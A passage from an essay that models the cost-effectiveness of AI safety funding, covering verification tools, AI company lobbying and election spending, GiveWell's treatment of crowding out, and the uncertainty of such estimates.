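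**Verification tools for agreements** would let countries or companies check that others are keeping to a limit on AI development. If the tools raise the chance of an agreement from 5% to 7%, and an agreement would reduce risk by 500 units, then *D* is 0.02 × 500 = 10. Risk compensation could be negative, because developers who can see each other's progress may find it easier to hold back even without a formal agreement.

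Coefficient Giving's recruitment post lists verification technology as another gap, so *c* is probably low today. *c* would rise if the US government supported such tools itself, as the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked. Some people doubt that the leading countries will ever accept limits. If they are right, *D* is close to zero. Tools that miss cheating could be worse than none, because honest developers would slow down and one that cheated would take the lead.

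### How much does lobbying undo policy advocacy?

Policy advocacy needs the same treatment, with *r* replaced by the share lost to opposing lobbyists. Companies now spend more on lobbying than they used to. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. About half of the $37 million they had spent since the start of 2024 came in 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) adds up the companies' filings to get $5.79 million for the quarter, and attributes the difference to accounting methods.

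Older companies show less sign of a reaction. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times, reports that in the first half of 2026 lobbying spending nearly doubled at OpenAI and nearly tripled at Anthropic, but barely changed at Google and Microsoft. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

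Counting all of this lobbying as opposition to safety would be wrong. POGO notes that some AI companies favour more oversight. Infobae's list of lobbying topics includes export controls, electricity costs, and antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors. Such protection could help companies agree on safety measures.

Election spending shows more clearly how two sides react to each other. Leading the Future, a political fundraising network that wants light regulation, launched in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and several technology investors. Public First, which wants stricter rules, followed months later to counter it, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The industry therefore moved first in federal elections, although earlier campaigns for state laws may have provoked it.

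Leading the Future and Public First had their biggest fight over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress in a June 2026 primary. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost 39% to 35%, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*.

Leading the Future then lost support because of the win. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff protested. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that Public First Action, the opposing group, raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, which its organisers attributed to a backlash. Public First spent more than $63 million on the elections and Leading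 the Future at least $54 million. Sledge calculates that by late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to closely contested general election races. The observers he interviewed thought this was because the industry had realised how unpopular it was.

Supporters of advocacy argue that opponents can't cancel it completely, because lobbying costs money, people distrust technology companies, and each extra dollar buys less influence than the last. For example, suppose a side's influence grows with the square root of its spending. Advocates who increase their spending from $25 million to $36 million gain one unit of influence. An industry already spending $100 million would have to spend another $21 million to cancel the effect of the advocates' extra $11 million. But if the industry got twice as much influence from the same spending, it could cancel the advocates' gain for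 about $10 million. Either amount would be tiny compared with the leading companies' computing bills.

A study of the Waxman–Markey climate bill, which failed in the US Congress in 2010, supports both sides of this argument. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode used market prices to estimate which companies would gain or lose from the bill, then compared this with what each company spent on lobbying. According to emLab's *The social cost of political lobbying around climate policy*, they found diminishing returns, as supporters of advocacy would expect, but also that expected losers lobbied more effectively than expected winners. UC Santa Barbara reports that lobbying by both groups together cut the bill's chances from 55% to 42%. The study compared companies only with each other, so it doesn't show how well charities would do against them.

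Opponents of regulation also have an easier task. NDTV Profit notes that a bill has to pass both houses of Congress and avoid a veto, while opponents need to stop it only once. Elections may do little to reduce this advantage. Of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Leading the Future chose many safe seats, so these results are weak evidence of its influence on voters, but it may still have gained access to lawmakers who can block or weaken a bill.

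Suppose a campaign would make a good law 5 percentage points more likely if nobody opposed it, and the law would reduce risk by 200 units. *D* in the formula is then 10 units. If crowding out removes 10% of that and lobbyists reverse three-fifths of the rest, 3.6 units remain. If the campaign also makes a bad law slightly more likely, adding 1 unit of risk, the net reduction is 2.6 units, about the same as for the training method. The campaign could backfire if it provoked something worse than a defeat, such as a weak federal law that overrode stronger state ones.

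### What funders do in practice

GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, includes crowding out in its estimates. Its paper *The fungibility question* (2024) uses the example of a programme that gives children medicine to prevent malaria. GiveWell thinks there is a 20% chance that another large funder would pay for the programme in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and a 65% chance in Togo. Partly for this reason, it rates the programme in Sokoto as about 30 times as cost-effective as giving people cash, but the one in Togo as only 11 times.

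GiveWell also estimates what the other funder would do with the money it saved. It values the Global Fund's alternative spending at about 14% as much as spending on the malaria programme. If the same figure applies to both possible funders, displacement lowers the value of a grant by about 17% in Sokoto and 56% in Togo.

A reader asked whether these probabilities came "out of a hat". GiveWell's staff replied that the probabilities were subjective guesses, which GiveWell publishes with ranges, and that the staff needed a best guess to make a decision. They sometimes check afterwards whether programmes they turned down found money elsewhere. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) mentions one such case, in which other funders paid for some of the malaria net distributions that a charity had considered but not funded.

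AI safety funders more often deal with crowding out by looking for work that nobody is doing. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* says that most useful activities may have no significant project working on them, such as policy work in neglected countries and software that protects models from theft. A funder recruiting founders has reason to emphasise such gaps, but if the claim is right, *c* is low for many new projects.

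For established groups, whether a donation displaces other funding depends on why the group still needs money. Coefficient Giving's recruitment post says that missing one hire can leave tens of millions of dollars unspent for another year. When a commenter asked why several well-known safety groups still had room for more money, the reply was that some want a wider range of donors, some would spend extra money on work below Coefficient Giving's required return, and some are waiting for its staff to review them. A small donor who pays for work below that standard probably displaces nothing, though the work may be less valuable. A donor who funds a group awaiting review may only bring forward a grant that Coefficient Giving would have made later.

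Other funders choose work that companies are unlikely to support. Manifund lists speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI among Jaan Tallinn's priorities. Choosing such work keeps *c* low, but the funder still has to consider lobbying and other reactions.

### Are these chains of guesses too uncertain to use?

A donor may reasonably distrust a calculation with so many invented numbers. In the worked example, if *D*, 1 − *c* and 1 − *r* could each be half or double the donor's guess, the total could be anywhere from −0.6 units (all three halved) to 27 (all three doubled). Someone who already dislikes a project can also keep adding reasons why it might backfire until the total turns negative.

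Leaving a reaction out of an estimate amounts to guessing that it is zero. That can be a good choice when the reaction is small. GiveWell treats the chance that the Nigerian government would pay for the malaria programme as zero, since a slightly higher figure would barely change the result. But if an *r* of 0.9 is quite plausible and would reverse the decision, leaving the reaction out is risky.

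Some uncertainty also matters less when choosing between projects than when judging one alone. If companies respond to two projects in the same way and the side effects are equal, the project with more benefit left after crowding out is better at any *r* below 1. A donor who is confident that *r* is below 1 can then choose between them without knowing its exact value.

Guesses about crowding out are easier to improve than guesses about the other terms. A funder can write down how likely a rejected project is to find money elsewhere, then check a year later whether it did. Guesses about risk compensation are harder to check because funders rarely see AI companies' release plans.
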